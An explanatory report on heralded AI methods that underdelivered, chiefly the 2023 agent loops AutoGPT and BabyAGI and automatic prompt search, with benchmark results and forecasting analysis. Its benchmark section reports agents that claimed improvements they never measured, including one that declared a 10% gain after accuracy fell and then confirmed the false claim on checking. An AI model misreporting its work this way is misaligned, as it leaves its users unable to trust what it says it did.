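# AI methods that promised large gains and fell short, and what they imply for the expected rate of breakthroughs

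## What counts as a paradigm addition, and what counts as falling short

A paradigm addition is a new method that, when added to the existing way of building AI systems, makes those systems much more capable across a wide range of tasks. The Transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, is the usual example. People who forecast the future of AI often use past additions to estimate how soon to expect another, but those additions are all methods that worked. In the same years, researchers and companies announced other methods with similar confidence and got less from them.

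This report covers four methods that promised large gains and fell short. Agent loops are programs that repeatedly ask a language model for its next action and carry it out. Prompt search automatically looks for better-worded instructions. Retrieval fetches documents for a model to read before it answers, which was supposed to stop it making things up. Long context windows let a model take in very large amounts of text at once, as a substitute for memory. Judging these methods requires some background on how language models work and a fixed definition of falling short.

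### Training, prompting and the later additions

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers train it on enormous quantities of writing. When it predicts a token wrongly, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with advisers from over 30 countries. The Transformer's contribution is a mechanism called attention, which helps the model pick out the parts of its input that matter most for the current word.

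A language model continues whatever prompt a user types. After pre-training alone, it continues the prompt the way a web page might. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, because pages with lists of questions are common. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from doing what the user asked.

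OpenAI researchers developed a remedy with three steps. First, hired contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, to imitate those answers, a method called instruction tuning. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. In the third step, reinforcement learning, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The second and third steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

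The gain was large. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the input, InstructGPT added invented information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI ran these comparisons itself, on prompts from its own customers, though a second group of contractors who had produced none of the training data showed about the same preferences. Instruction tuning alone did less well, at least with the public data then available. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on each of two public collections of language tasks with instructions attached, and the resulting models won only 27% and 30% of comparisons against a baseline tuned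 on the contractors' answers, compared with 73% for InstructGPT.

Reasoning training came later and uses a different source of reward. Developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reward correct answers. The model learns to write out a long series of intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then argues that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settles on the coffee bean. Writing out these steps takes extra computation when the model is used, which is why people also speak of "test-time compute".

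OpenAI brought the method to wide notice in September 2024 with its o1 model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's own report on the model, placed o1 in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 students in a qualifier for the USA Math Olympiad.

### The remembered landmarks

In May 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander gave a fairly typical list of six discoveries that led to modern language models. He was arguing, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, against people who think that large language models can never reach general intelligence and that the danger is therefore remote. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* lists four.

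| Landmark | What it is | Date in Astral Codex Ten | Date in Freethink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Connected units with adjustable weights | 1950s | not listed |
| Multi-layer perceptron | Such units stacked in several layers | 1967 | not listed |
| Modern deep learning | Networks of many layers, trained on large datasets | 2010 | 2012 |
| Transformer | The attention-based design described above | 2017 | 2017 |
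| RLHF and chatbots | Training on human preferences | 2022 | 2022 |
| Chain of thought, test-time compute | Reasoning models | 2024 | 2024 |

Every entry on Alexander's list is a success. He presents the list as an evolutionary tree and asks which ancestors a future system would share with today's models, so he has good reason to leave out failed methods. But he also uses the list's dates to forecast the next paradigm, and the omission matters when the list is treated as a record of how AI research usually goes.

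The dates in these lists are also less exact than they look. Freethink credits the InstructGPT paper with being the first, "to my knowledge", to propose RLHF, but Ouyang and colleagues themselves trace the technique to 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games. In 2022, RLHF visibly succeeded in a language model. These lists tend to date a method by the year it succeeded, so they leave out the years when it was merely promising, as well as the methods that never got past that stage.

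The length of a list depends on how significant an advance must be to qualify. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, named one focus of development for each year: RLHF for 2022, a low-compute form of fine-tuning called LoRA for 2023, an extra training phase called mid-training for 2024, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems for 2025. The entries for 2023 and 2024 appear on neither of the other lists. Raschka was recording what developers concentrated on, which is a lower standard than a landmark discovery. Counting his entries as additions gives twice as many for those four years as Alexander's list does.

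In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, draws a distinction that helps define what counts as a paradigm addition. He writes that most new ideas "shift the curve", meaning they let a developer reach the same performance for less money. If a $10 million training run solves 40% of some set of coding tasks, an idea worth a factor of two gets the same result for $5 million. He says companies find small improvements of this sort all the time, and very occasionally one worth a factor of ten. Paradigm shifts are rarer, and happen when companies change what they are scaling up or add a new type of scaling to training. His example is reasoning training, which RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) likewise calls "an additional paradigm" that emerged in 2024.

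A paradigm addition here means something close to Amodei's shift of paradigm, with the emphasis on the size and breadth of the gain. Steady efficiency improvements do not count, although over several years they may add up to more than any single landmark. A new design that only matches the old one does not count either. For example, Freethink describes researchers who spent about a year adjusting an alternative to the Transformer in hundreds of ways and only roughly matched its performance on the same data.

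The word "general" in the definition is hard to apply. Amodei himself said in January 2025 that reasoning training greatly improved results on "certain select, objectively measurable tasks" such as mathematics and coding competitions, and on reasoning that resembles them. From that description alone, one could have called it a specialist technique. Some methods will be borderline for a year or more, and reasonable people will disagree about whether to count them.

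### Heralded, underdelivered, and the two rates

A method is heralded if someone publicly predicted a large gain from it before the evidence was in. It underdelivered if it had not achieved that gain by the time the prediction implied. A method that underdelivered may still be good, and may even be in daily use in thousands of products, if the prediction was too ambitious.

Two rates are easy to confuse:

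- hit rate = heralded methods that became paradigm additions ÷ all heralded methods
- addition rate = paradigm additions ÷ years

In a hypothetical example, researchers herald 20 methods in ten years, and three become paradigm additions. The hit rate is 15%, and the addition rate is 0.3 a year. An addition that nobody heralded would raise the addition rate but not the hit rate.

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from successes alone because the failures have dropped out of view. Someone whose grandmother's food mixer still runs after sixty years may decide that manufacturers used to build things to last, without counting the mixers that broke and were thrown away. In the invented example, a person who remembers only the three methods that worked would put the hit rate at 100%. How forgetting the failures affects estimates of the addition rate is a harder question that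 needs a separate argument.

### Three fates of a method that falls short

Some methods are abandoned, meaning that people stop using them and no later methods build on them. Withdrawing a product doesn't mean its method has been abandoned. OpenAI has withdrawn o1-preview from its service for developers and marked o1 as deprecated, but reasoning training is widely used. Abandonment can also be temporary. The mathematics behind today's reinforcement learning goes back at least to 1992, according to Freethink, and the next breakthrough may well be another old idea revived.

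A method can also disappear because model training absorbs it. Users of earlier models learned to add "think step by step" to a prompt because it drew out intermediate steps and often improved the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* explains that the company trained its reasoning models to think for longer, and The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's advice to leave the phrase out because the behaviour is already built in. The phrase was useful in its day, so it serves here only as an example of absorption. Such cases are hard to classify. Here the idea succeeded, but anyone who had predicted a lasting advantage from clever prompting would have been wrong.

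Some methods succeed later than promised. Programming by AI agents is the most likely example. Martin Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates an important point in AI-assisted programming to November 2025, when Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5, and says that in late 2025 he wrote his last lines of code by hand after almost four decades. Simon Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, picks the same month. These are two experienced programmers' impressions, and they are not fully independent, because Fowler quotes Willison on the point. Willison thinks the models improved by small steps until one step crossed "an invisible capability line" and many harder problems became feasible. If so, a sound method can go unused for years until models are good enough to run it.

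### The standard for each case

Each of the four cases needs a dated claim, a test of that claim, and the method's position in 2026. The claim needs a date because enthusiasm is easy to reinterpret afterwards, and because "within the time implied" means nothing without a starting point. The test has to measure what the claim promised, so a method that was supposed to eliminate false statements does not pass by making answers more up to date. The position in 2026 matters because most of the tests used models that developers have since replaced, so a poor result from 2023 may not apply to current models.

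Reasoning training is an example of a method that qualifies as a paradigm addition. Amodei predicted its gains in a January 2025 essay, writing that the new paradigm was early on its curve and "therefore can make big gains quickly". OpenAI's announcement of o1 hardly counts as a prediction, because it already included results. Bengio and colleagues record that experimental reasoning systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level later in 2025. In a review of that year quoted by Willison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy credited most of the year's progress in capability to this stage of training. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that improvements came increasingly from work after pre-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Amodei's claim held up, although he had a commercial interest in making it and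 Karpathy's remark is a judgement unsupported by measurement.

The four cases that follow are included because they disappointed, so their number does not measure how often methods fail, just as the six entries on Alexander's list do not measure how often methods succeed. Combining them into a hit rate of six in ten would not solve this, since the result would depend entirely on how many of each kind someone collected. A reliable hit rate requires a cohort of methods listed before the outcomes were known, so that the failures stay in the count. The four cases can show in more detail how confident claims fail.

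## Autonomous agent loops: AutoGPT and BabyAGI in 2023

An agent loop gives a language model the result of each action before prompting it for the next, and stops when the model signals that the task is finished or a person shuts it off. It does not need a person to read each reply and decide what to type next, as an ordinary chat does. In the spring of 2023, two such programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, convinced many people that existing models could do long tasks alone.

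### Release and reception

Toran Bruce Richards, an Edinburgh-based developer with a background in video-game software, uploaded AutoGPT to GitHub on 30 March 2023. An earlier version under another name dates from 16 March, according to Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT*. Richards presented the program as an AI that would set up and run businesses to increase its owner's net worth. It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month.

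BabyAGI followed on 2 April. Its creator, Yohei Nakajima, is a partner at a venture capital firm and describes himself as more an investor than a programmer. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Nakajima had watched people use ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for start-ups and wondered whether GPT-4 could run a company by itself. A friend who saw his prototype came up with the name. Kahn made clear that BabyAGI was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), despite its name.

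Neither man trained a model. Both programs sent prompts over the internet to existing models, with a charge for each call. Latent Space's newsletter article *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, from April 2023, counted fewer than 150 lines of code in BabyAGI's first version and about 7,300 in AutoGPT. Anyone with an OpenAI account could try them within an afternoon, which probably helped them spread. AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on GitHub on 21 April, and BabyAGI had about 12,000, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*. Stars work like bookmarks, so they measure interest, and people can star a program without ever running it.

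The predictions came just as fast. By 11 April people on Twitter were repeating a remark by Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, that AutoGPT was the "next frontier of prompt engineering". Another post, of 12 April, called it "the next BIG thing in AI". The education blog Learning Ecosystems collected both. Karpathy reasoned that one call to GPT is a bit like one thought, and that a loop of calls makes an agent that can perceive, think and act, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 goes a little AGI with Auto-GPT*. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn in mid-April that language models were quite limited but that agents built on GPT were "potentially much more powerful".

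People expected agent loops to succeed by different dates, and the verdict on the loops depends heavily on which date one picks. Latent Space called autonomous agents the "fifth killer app" of the new AI, but compared the agents of 2023 with the self-driving cars of about 2015 and expected people to hand over control gradually during the following decade. That prediction has years left to run. Others expected much faster progress. In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger thezvi wrote in April 2023 that the program had accomplished almost nothing so far, but he expected much better versions within weeks. He also expected several large jumps in capability, even if the underlying models stayed the same, because so many obvious improvements to the surrounding software had not been tried. A Hacker News user, disappointed after spending $10, predicted that AutoGPT would be "amazing in a year or so".

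The claim to test is therefore that within about a year, a loop around a model like GPT-4 would greatly extend what the model could do. Some people in the field doubted this from the start. Aleksa Gordic, a former DeepMind researcher, complained that enthusiasts were presenting AutoGPT as though it had "basically solved everything". Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, told Kahn it was not yet clear what such agents were suited for or how they would handle the wide variety of tasks the public would give them.

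### One cycle of AutoGPT

Dan Chen of the investment firm Sequoia Capital spent an afternoon in spring 2023 reading the code of the popular agents, and concluded in *Exploring Autonomous Agents* that the core was simple. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, follows the program as it works on a short story about flowers. Together, the two accounts show what happens in a cycle.

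1. The user types in a goal.
2. The program builds a prompt. It contains the goal, the commands available (searching Google, reading or writing a file, running code) and as much of the earlier history as fits. It also tells the model to reply in JSON, a fixed text format that another program can read.
3. The model replies with its "thoughts" and one proposed command. For the flower story, it announced that it would research, write and edit the piece, and proposed a Google search for types of flowers and their meanings.
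4. The program can send the proposal back to the model in a separate call and ask whether the action is a good one.
5. The user approves the command, unless they have switched on "continuous mode", in which AutoGPT goes ahead without asking.
6. The program runs the search. The model itself only ever produces text.
7. The program saves the search results and the model's reply, adds them to the next prompt, and starts again from step 2.

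The saved history matters because a long job soon produces more text than fits in the model's context window. AutoGPT could keep its history in a vector database, which finds stored passages by similarity of meaning, though Chen thought an ordinary file would have worked just as well. The forum post described a more basic flaw. The saved record already included the model's reply, and the program then added the recent conversation, which also included it, so the model apparently read each of its replies twice.

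This cycle did not change the model's weights, so, as Sequoia Capital noted, an agent learned little from its mistakes and nothing from previous runs. About a month after the release, Chatterjee observed in *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* that a user who had a Thanksgiving recipe and then wanted one for Christmas would pay for the whole process again.

### BabyAGI's task list

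AutoGPT prompts the model for one action at a time, while BabyAGI keeps a list of tasks and has the model revise it after each one. If the goal is a meal plan for a week, for example, the first task might be to find out which foods the family dislikes. Latent Space divides BabyAGI into four parts, which handle context, execution, task creation and prioritisation.

The context part searches the stored results of earlier tasks for anything relevant to the current one. The execution part sends the model the task and this material, and stores the answer. The task-creation part then gives the model the latest result and prompts it for new tasks, such as "find three dinners without fish" and "write a shopping list". Finally, the prioritisation part has the model order the whole list, putting the dinners before the shopping. The program then takes the top task and repeats the process.

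Kahn reports that Nakajima's original version did not act on its answers, and that other developers, including the team behind the programming toolkit LangChain, wrote versions that could use the internet. The model in the original version could therefore "complete" the task about the family's tastes by writing a plausible answer. No outside information would contradict that answer, and later tasks would build on it.

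The Latent Space newsletter was enthusiastic but saw a difficulty in task creation, which must not produce pointless tasks or leave out necessary ones. Microsoft's *Sparks of AGI* paper had named planning as a notable weakness of GPT-4, and the newsletter concluded that reliable planning would probably need better models.

### What the tests found

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), the broadest test, appeared in November 2023 with 466 questions that are easy for a person with a web browser. One asks for the enrolment figure of a clinical trial on acne, as listed on a US government website. Each question has one short correct answer, so a computer can mark it. Level 1 questions take a person up to about five steps, Level 2 questions take between five and ten, and Level 3 questions can take any number. One of the six authors worked at AutoGPT, so the test is unlikely to have been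 designed to make AutoGPT look bad.

| System | Level 1 correct | Level 2 correct | Level 3 correct | Minutes per question (Levels 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 and 0.15 |
| AutoGPT running on GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 and 11.7 |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 and 0.53 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 and 10.5 |

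AutoGPT answered somewhat more of the easy (Level 1) questions than GPT-4 alone and fewer of the harder ones. Mialon and colleagues call its results disappointing compared with GPT-4 alone even at Level 1, which contradicts their own figures. Its results on the harder questions were clearly poor, with only one correct answer out of 245 (0.4%). On the 300 questions whose answers the benchmark's creators kept private, *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports overall scores of 5% for AutoGPT and 4% for GPT-4, or 15 correct answers against 12. AutoGPT took about as long per question as a person does.

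GPT-4 used tools well when a person chose them, but AutoGPT, which was supposed to make that person unnecessary, did much worse. The researchers tested GPT-4 with plugins, which were add-ons that let ChatGPT browse the web, read files or run code. They picked suitable plugins for each question by hand, and GPT-4 then got twice as many Level 1 questions right as AutoGPT did. The comparison is imperfect because the plugins worked only inside ChatGPT, while AutoGPT reached the model through OpenAI's interface for programmers. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's prompt and settings were partly to blame for its poor result, and wanted a new test.

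*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on 13 machine-learning research tasks, such as improving an image classifier or speeding up a slow program. An agent succeeded if it beat the starting code by at least 10%. Most runs allowed up to 50 actions and five hours. The study compared AutoGPT with two other agents. One was a plain LangChain loop using ReAct, a method in which the model writes a short piece of reasoning before each action. The other was the researchers' own, a similar loop that also made the model keep a research plan and check its claims at each step. Every agent attempted every task eight times with each of two models.

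| Agent | Success with GPT-4 Turbo | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 2.9% | 13.5% |
| LangChain's ReAct loop | 1.0% | 33.7% |
| Huang and colleagues' agent | 26.0% | 37.5% |

With Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from early 2024, the plain loop succeeded two and a half times as often as AutoGPT, although AutoGPT had more elaborate tools, including Google search. Huang and colleagues think the plain loop's simplicity partly explains this, because it left the required format of the final answer unchanged. The researchers built one of the three agents themselves and had to adapt the other two to their tasks, so their own agent's lead is somewhat suspect, but that doesn't explain why AutoGPT did worse than the plain loop, which they had also adapted.

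The earliest and most favourable test was Yang, Yue and He's *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023), which ran an AutoGPT-style loop in two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, the agent reads descriptions of a house and has to carry out chores such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. In WebShop, it has to search a copy of Amazon's catalogue with over a million items and buy a product that matches a description. The team compared the loop with smaller models that other researchers had trained specifically for each environment to imitate successful examples.

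On 134 ALFWorld games, the loop with GPT-4 succeeded 48.5% of the time and the specially trained model 30.6%, even though the loop was allowed fewer steps. This was a real success for a general program not trained for housework. On 50 WebShop shopping tasks, the scores were 24% and 22.7%, a difference of less than one purchase. GPT-4 was better at judging when to buy. It often ended without a purchase, and 35% of its purchases were correct, compared with 23% for the trained model, which always bought something.

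The conditions were easier than those AutoGPT's users faced. Each environment had a short list of possible actions, and the prompt included one to three examples of how to use each. Yang and colleagues saw poor performance without the examples. They did not test GPT-4 without the AutoGPT format, so the results cannot show how much AutoGPT's loop contributed.

### Repetition, invention and cost

Users' reports from the first weeks fit the test results. The most common complaint was repetition. Chatterjee cites complaints that AutoGPT had looped all night and produced nothing, and quotes a user who said it had completed none of the tasks they gave it. According to thezvi, it also lost focus and left things half finished. Thezvi adds that the favourable reports, mostly about market research, described work that GPT-4 or Bing could do without AutoGPT.

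In Chen's example of invention, an agent asked to plan a birthday party for the user's daughter started with her preferences and issued a command to open a file called "daughter_preferences.txt", which did not exist. He also describes agents that tried to read a post on Twitter, got an error message because they weren't logged in, and could not work out what to do next.

Huang and colleagues studied such failures more systematically by reading the records of every run on one image-classification task. They counted a run as a hallucination if the agent claimed to know something it had not found out, or made up a result. In a typical case, the agent edited a program and reported an improvement without running it. In one record, an agent using an early Claude model noted a starting accuracy of 51.80%, measured 26.35% after its changes, and declared an improvement of 10%. The prompt required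 the model to check its facts at every step, and the model confirmed the claim when it checked.

Agents also failed because they made bad plans, mostly in the first few steps, and rarely recovered from them. For every model except Claude 3 Opus, longer runs tended to make the result worse, as the extra attempts often damaged work that had been better a few steps earlier.

GPT-4 cost three cents per thousand prompt tokens, and its standard version accepted about 8,000 tokens. Because AutoGPT resent its history with every call, a long job would keep the prompt nearly full, at about 24 cents a step. Fifty such steps would cost $12, close to the $10 that the Hacker News user lost. Failed attempts add to the cost of each success. Huang and colleagues estimate $231 per successful task with GPT-4 Turbo, but they seem to have divided the $60 cost of all 13 tasks by the success rate. Dividing the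 average cost of one task by that rate gives about $18.

### Why long tasks fail

Compounding errors explain much of the gap between an impressive demonstration and a useful agent. Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right will finish a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) and a 50-step task about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰).

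Small improvements in p have large effects on long tasks. An agent has an even chance of finishing about 14 steps at 95% reliability per step, 69 steps at 99%, and nearly 700 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage. This may explain Simon Willison's impression that models improved in small increments until many harder problems suddenly became feasible. Someone whose work takes 50 steps would hardly notice an improvement from 90% to 95%, because the agent would still nearly always fail, but an improvement from 95% to 99% would raise its chance of finishing to about 61%.

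The assumption that one failure ruins the task is too strict, because an agent may notice a mistake and repair it. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p and repairs a share r of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step is p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, the effective rate is 0.99, and the chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 8% to 61%. The agent is no better at performing a single step, and the repairs take some additional steps.

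To repair a mistake, an agent must recognise it and know what to do about it. The agents of 2023 were weak at both. The one that reported a fall in accuracy as an improvement did not recognise its mistake, and the ones that failed to open the Twitter post received a clear error message but could not fix the problem. For such agents, r was close to zero and the strict formula was roughly right.

GAIA's results allow a rough check of the formula. If Level 2 questions take about twice as many steps as Level 1 questions, the Level 2 score should be the square of the Level 1 score. For GPT-4 with plugins, that gives 9.2%, and the actual score was 9.7%. For people, it gives 88%, and they scored 92%. For AutoGPT, it gives about 2%, and the actual score was 0.4%. People did a little better than predicted, as one would expect if they correct their own mistakes, while AutoGPT did worse. However, three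 comparisons are weak evidence, and Level 2 questions also require a greater variety of tools.

A bad plan at the start can also break independence by making every later step more likely to go wrong. Success rates vary by task too. In MLAgentBench, the best agent succeeded in all eight attempts at predicting house prices and in none of its eight attempts at training a small language model. Its average success rate of 37.5% therefore doesn't mean that it had a 37.5% chance at any given task. On some tasks it lacked a necessary ability, and more attempts would not have helped.

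### Whether the loop or the model improved

Scores on GAIA rose a great deal after 2023. *AutoAgent* (2025) lists h2oGPTe Agent at 63.6% on the benchmark's public questions early that year. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models on 165 public questions, using two scaffolds (the code, tools and prompts that turn a model into an agent). The best result was 64.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The answers to the public questions are available online, so some models may have seen them in training, and the comparison with AutoGPT's 5% on the private questions is loose. Marking errors, on the other hand, lower scores, because *AutoAgent* reports that the automatic marking rejects some correct answers for their wording. The improvement is still very large after generous allowance for both problems.

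Better scaffolds account for part of the improvement. *MMAC-Copilot* reports that FRIDAY, which used GPT-4 as AutoGPT did, answered 24% of the private questions, while AutoGPT answered 5%. On MLAgentBench, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 1% of runs with the plain loop and 26% with the loop that added planning and checking. The blogger thezvi was right that better software would make a considerable difference even if the model stayed the same. But FRIDAY still scored far below the 92% that people achieve, and it solved only 6% of the Level 3 questions.

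The evidence that the underlying model matters is at least as strong. Yang and colleagues ran the same AutoGPT-style loop with several different models. In ALFWorld, GPT-4 succeeded in 48.5% of games, an early Claude model in 8.2% and GPT-3.5 in 7.5%. The open model Vicuna scored zero because it could not produce replies in the required format.

In MLAgentBench, replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus raised the plain loop's success rate from 1% to 33.7%. It also nearly closed the gap between the plain loop and the more careful one, leaving a difference of four successes in 104 runs.

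The 2025 results look similar. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 49.7% in one of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* scaffolds and 50.3% in the other, a difference of one question. In the first scaffold, replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Opus 4 raised the score to 64.8%. The scaffold did affect Claude Opus 4, which scored 57.6% in the second one and cost $1,686 to run there instead of $666. However, the 64.8% score came from a setting labelled "High", so the two runs may not be strictly comparable.

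These results suggest that a scaffold helps most when the model has the specific weakness the scaffold corrects. Huang and colleagues had to make GPT-4 Turbo write down a plan and check its facts, while Claude 3 Opus did almost as well without those instructions. Newer models seem to do by default some of what the early developers tried to add with prompts, much as they now think step by step without being told to.

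VIPS's *AutoGPT (Original 2023)* marks the original script as deprecated, replaced by a newer platform of the same name, and describes several current agent toolkits as its descendants. But the method is widely used. The programming agents that Martin Fowler and Simon Willison credit with a turning point in November 2025 still propose an action, receive the result and continue. Agent loops fell short of the expectation of amazing results in a year or so. Latent Space's ten-year comparison with self-driving cars looks much more accurate, and may even prove too cautious.

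One reading is that the idea was right but early. Richards and Nakajima saw that a model could direct its own work, and they built programs with the same basic design as later successful agents, about two and a half years before the models were ready. Another reading is that the loop was easy to build and better models were what was missing. Researchers had published the ReAct method in 2022, and Nakajima, an investor who was new to GitHub, wrote a working loop in under 150 lines. Chen wrote in the spring of 2023 that agents would not truly work until models improved.

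The second reading fits the evidence better, although a good scaffold did improve GPT-4's performance a lot. This reading also affects how many paradigm additions one counts. If better training made the loop useful, listing both "reasoning models" and "agents" as additions of the mid-2020s would count much of the same gain twice. Whether a forecast should count a late success as a failure is a separate question that belongs with the discussion of forgotten failures.

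The recent success also may not extend far beyond programming. Fowler and Willison were writing about programming, where r is unusually high because a faulty program often crashes or fails a test, so the agent can detect its mistake and try again. Planning a party or researching a market offers no such test, and an agent that invents the daughter's preferences may finish the job without any sign that something is wrong. Better models can still raise p in such work, but programmers' experience is a poor guide to how quickly agents will become reliable at it.

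## Prompt search: using a model to find better instructions

In the agent tests, extra instructions to plan and check facts helped raise GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 1% to 26%. Better instructions might raise it further. In prompt search, a program looks for them by generating many candidates, scoring each one, and keeping the best.

Small changes in wording can affect a model's accuracy in ways that are hard to predict. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (not the Yang and colleagues who tested AutoGPT) tried short phrases on PaLM 2-L, a Google model. Their main benchmark was GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with 1,319 test questions. The model got 71.8% right with "Let's think step by step", 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together", and 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step",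 which combines the two.

### The search problem

Let p be a prompt, q a question and a its correct answer. Let f(p, q, a) be 1 if the model answers correctly when it receives p together with q, and 0 otherwise. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, define the best prompt as the one with the highest expected score:

p* = argmaxₚ E[f(p, q, a)]

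E is the average over all the questions people might want answered. Nobody has all of those questions, so the program uses the average over n examples with known answers:

S(p) = (1/n) Σ f(p, qᵢ, aᵢ)

A high S(p) is evidence of a high true average, but the two can differ, and that difference explains many of the disappointments below.

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights in many tiny steps. Words can't be changed in such small steps, and companies that sell access to a model usually hide its internals. Prompt search therefore relies on trial and error, and its methods differ mainly in how they choose the next prompt to try.

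### APE, OPRO and GEPA

Zhou and colleagues called their method Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE. APE shows a model a few inputs with their correct outputs, such as "cat" with "cats", and has it propose an instruction that could have produced them. It collects about 50 proposals and scores each on a small random sample of examples. It then discards the weak ones and scores the rest on further examples until a few remain, and returns the best. In an optional extra stage, the model writes variations on the leading candidates, but this improved results only marginally.

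Yang and colleagues' method, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), uses one model as the optimiser, which writes instructions, and another as the scorer, which tries to follow them.

1. The program scores a simple starting instruction, such as "Let's solve the problem", on a sample of training questions.
2. It builds a "meta-prompt" for the optimiser, with the 20 best instructions so far, their scores, three sample questions and a request for a new instruction that will score as high as possible.
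3. The optimiser writes eight new instructions.
4. The scorer answers the sample questions with each of them, and the program works out the accuracy.
5. The program adds the instructions and scores to its record and goes back to step 2, for up to 200 rounds.

For GSM8K the sample was about 260 questions, so a full run needs around 400,000 answers. Repeating the rounds did help here. When the optimiser wrote 50 instructions in a single round, none beat the starting phrase, which scored 60.8% on the test questions. The full method found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%, within about five rounds.

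GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues published in 2025, uses more information from each failure than OPRO, whose optimiser sees only a score for each earlier instruction. In GEPA, a model reads what went wrong in a small batch of failed attempts and rewrites the prompt accordingly. Yang and Li, who rebuilt the method for their own tests in *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026), explain that it chooses which prompt to rewrite by comparing scores on individual examples. A prompt with a mediocre average can survive if it is the best so far on one difficult question, because it may contain a useful idea that the leading prompt lacks. GEPA finally picks the prompt with the highest score on a separate validation set.

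Promptbreeder and DSPy, both from 2023, extended the idea. Promptbreeder evolves a population of prompts by having a model mutate them, and it also evolves the instructions that tell the model how to do so. DSPy is a toolkit for programs that call a model several times. The developer specifies each call's inputs and outputs, and DSPy searches for instructions and worked examples for the calls.

### The original claims

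These papers promised less than AutoGPT's admirers did. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their work "builds the foundation to control and steer generative artificial intelligence", and GEPA's subtitle states that prompt evolution "can outperform reinforcement learning". Neither is a forecast with a deadline. The more modest, testable claim is that automatic search reliably finds substantially better prompts than people would have used. For prompt search to count as a paradigm addition, its gains would also have to hold across many tasks and persist as models improve.

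In APE's first results, its instructions did at least as well as human ones on all 24 simple language tasks, such as forming plurals. Its typical score with InstructGPT was 0.810, against 0.749 for the human instructions. However, the human instructions were the reference descriptions that came with the tasks, and apparently nobody had tuned them for InstructGPT. APE also matched or beat the standard human prompt on 17 of 21 harder tasks.

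APE's gain in mathematics was much smaller. Researchers had already raised InstructGPT's GSM8K score from 10.4% to 40.7% with a phrase they found by hand, "Let's think step by step". APE's search produced a longer variant, which began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and also mentioned making sure of the answer. This raised the score to 43.0%.

OPRO's best-known result is the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." It scored 80.2% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, 8.4 points above "Let's think step by step". The choice of model mattered more than the phrase "Take a deep breath". That phrase was probably not important, since another of OPRO's prompts, "Break this down", scored 79.9%.

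| Scores on GSM8K | No instruction | "Let's think step by step" | APE's prompt | Best OPRO prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, pre-trained only | 34.0% | 71.8% | 58.8% | 80.2% |
| text-bison, instruction-tuned | 56.8% | 64.4% | 65.6% | 68.5% |

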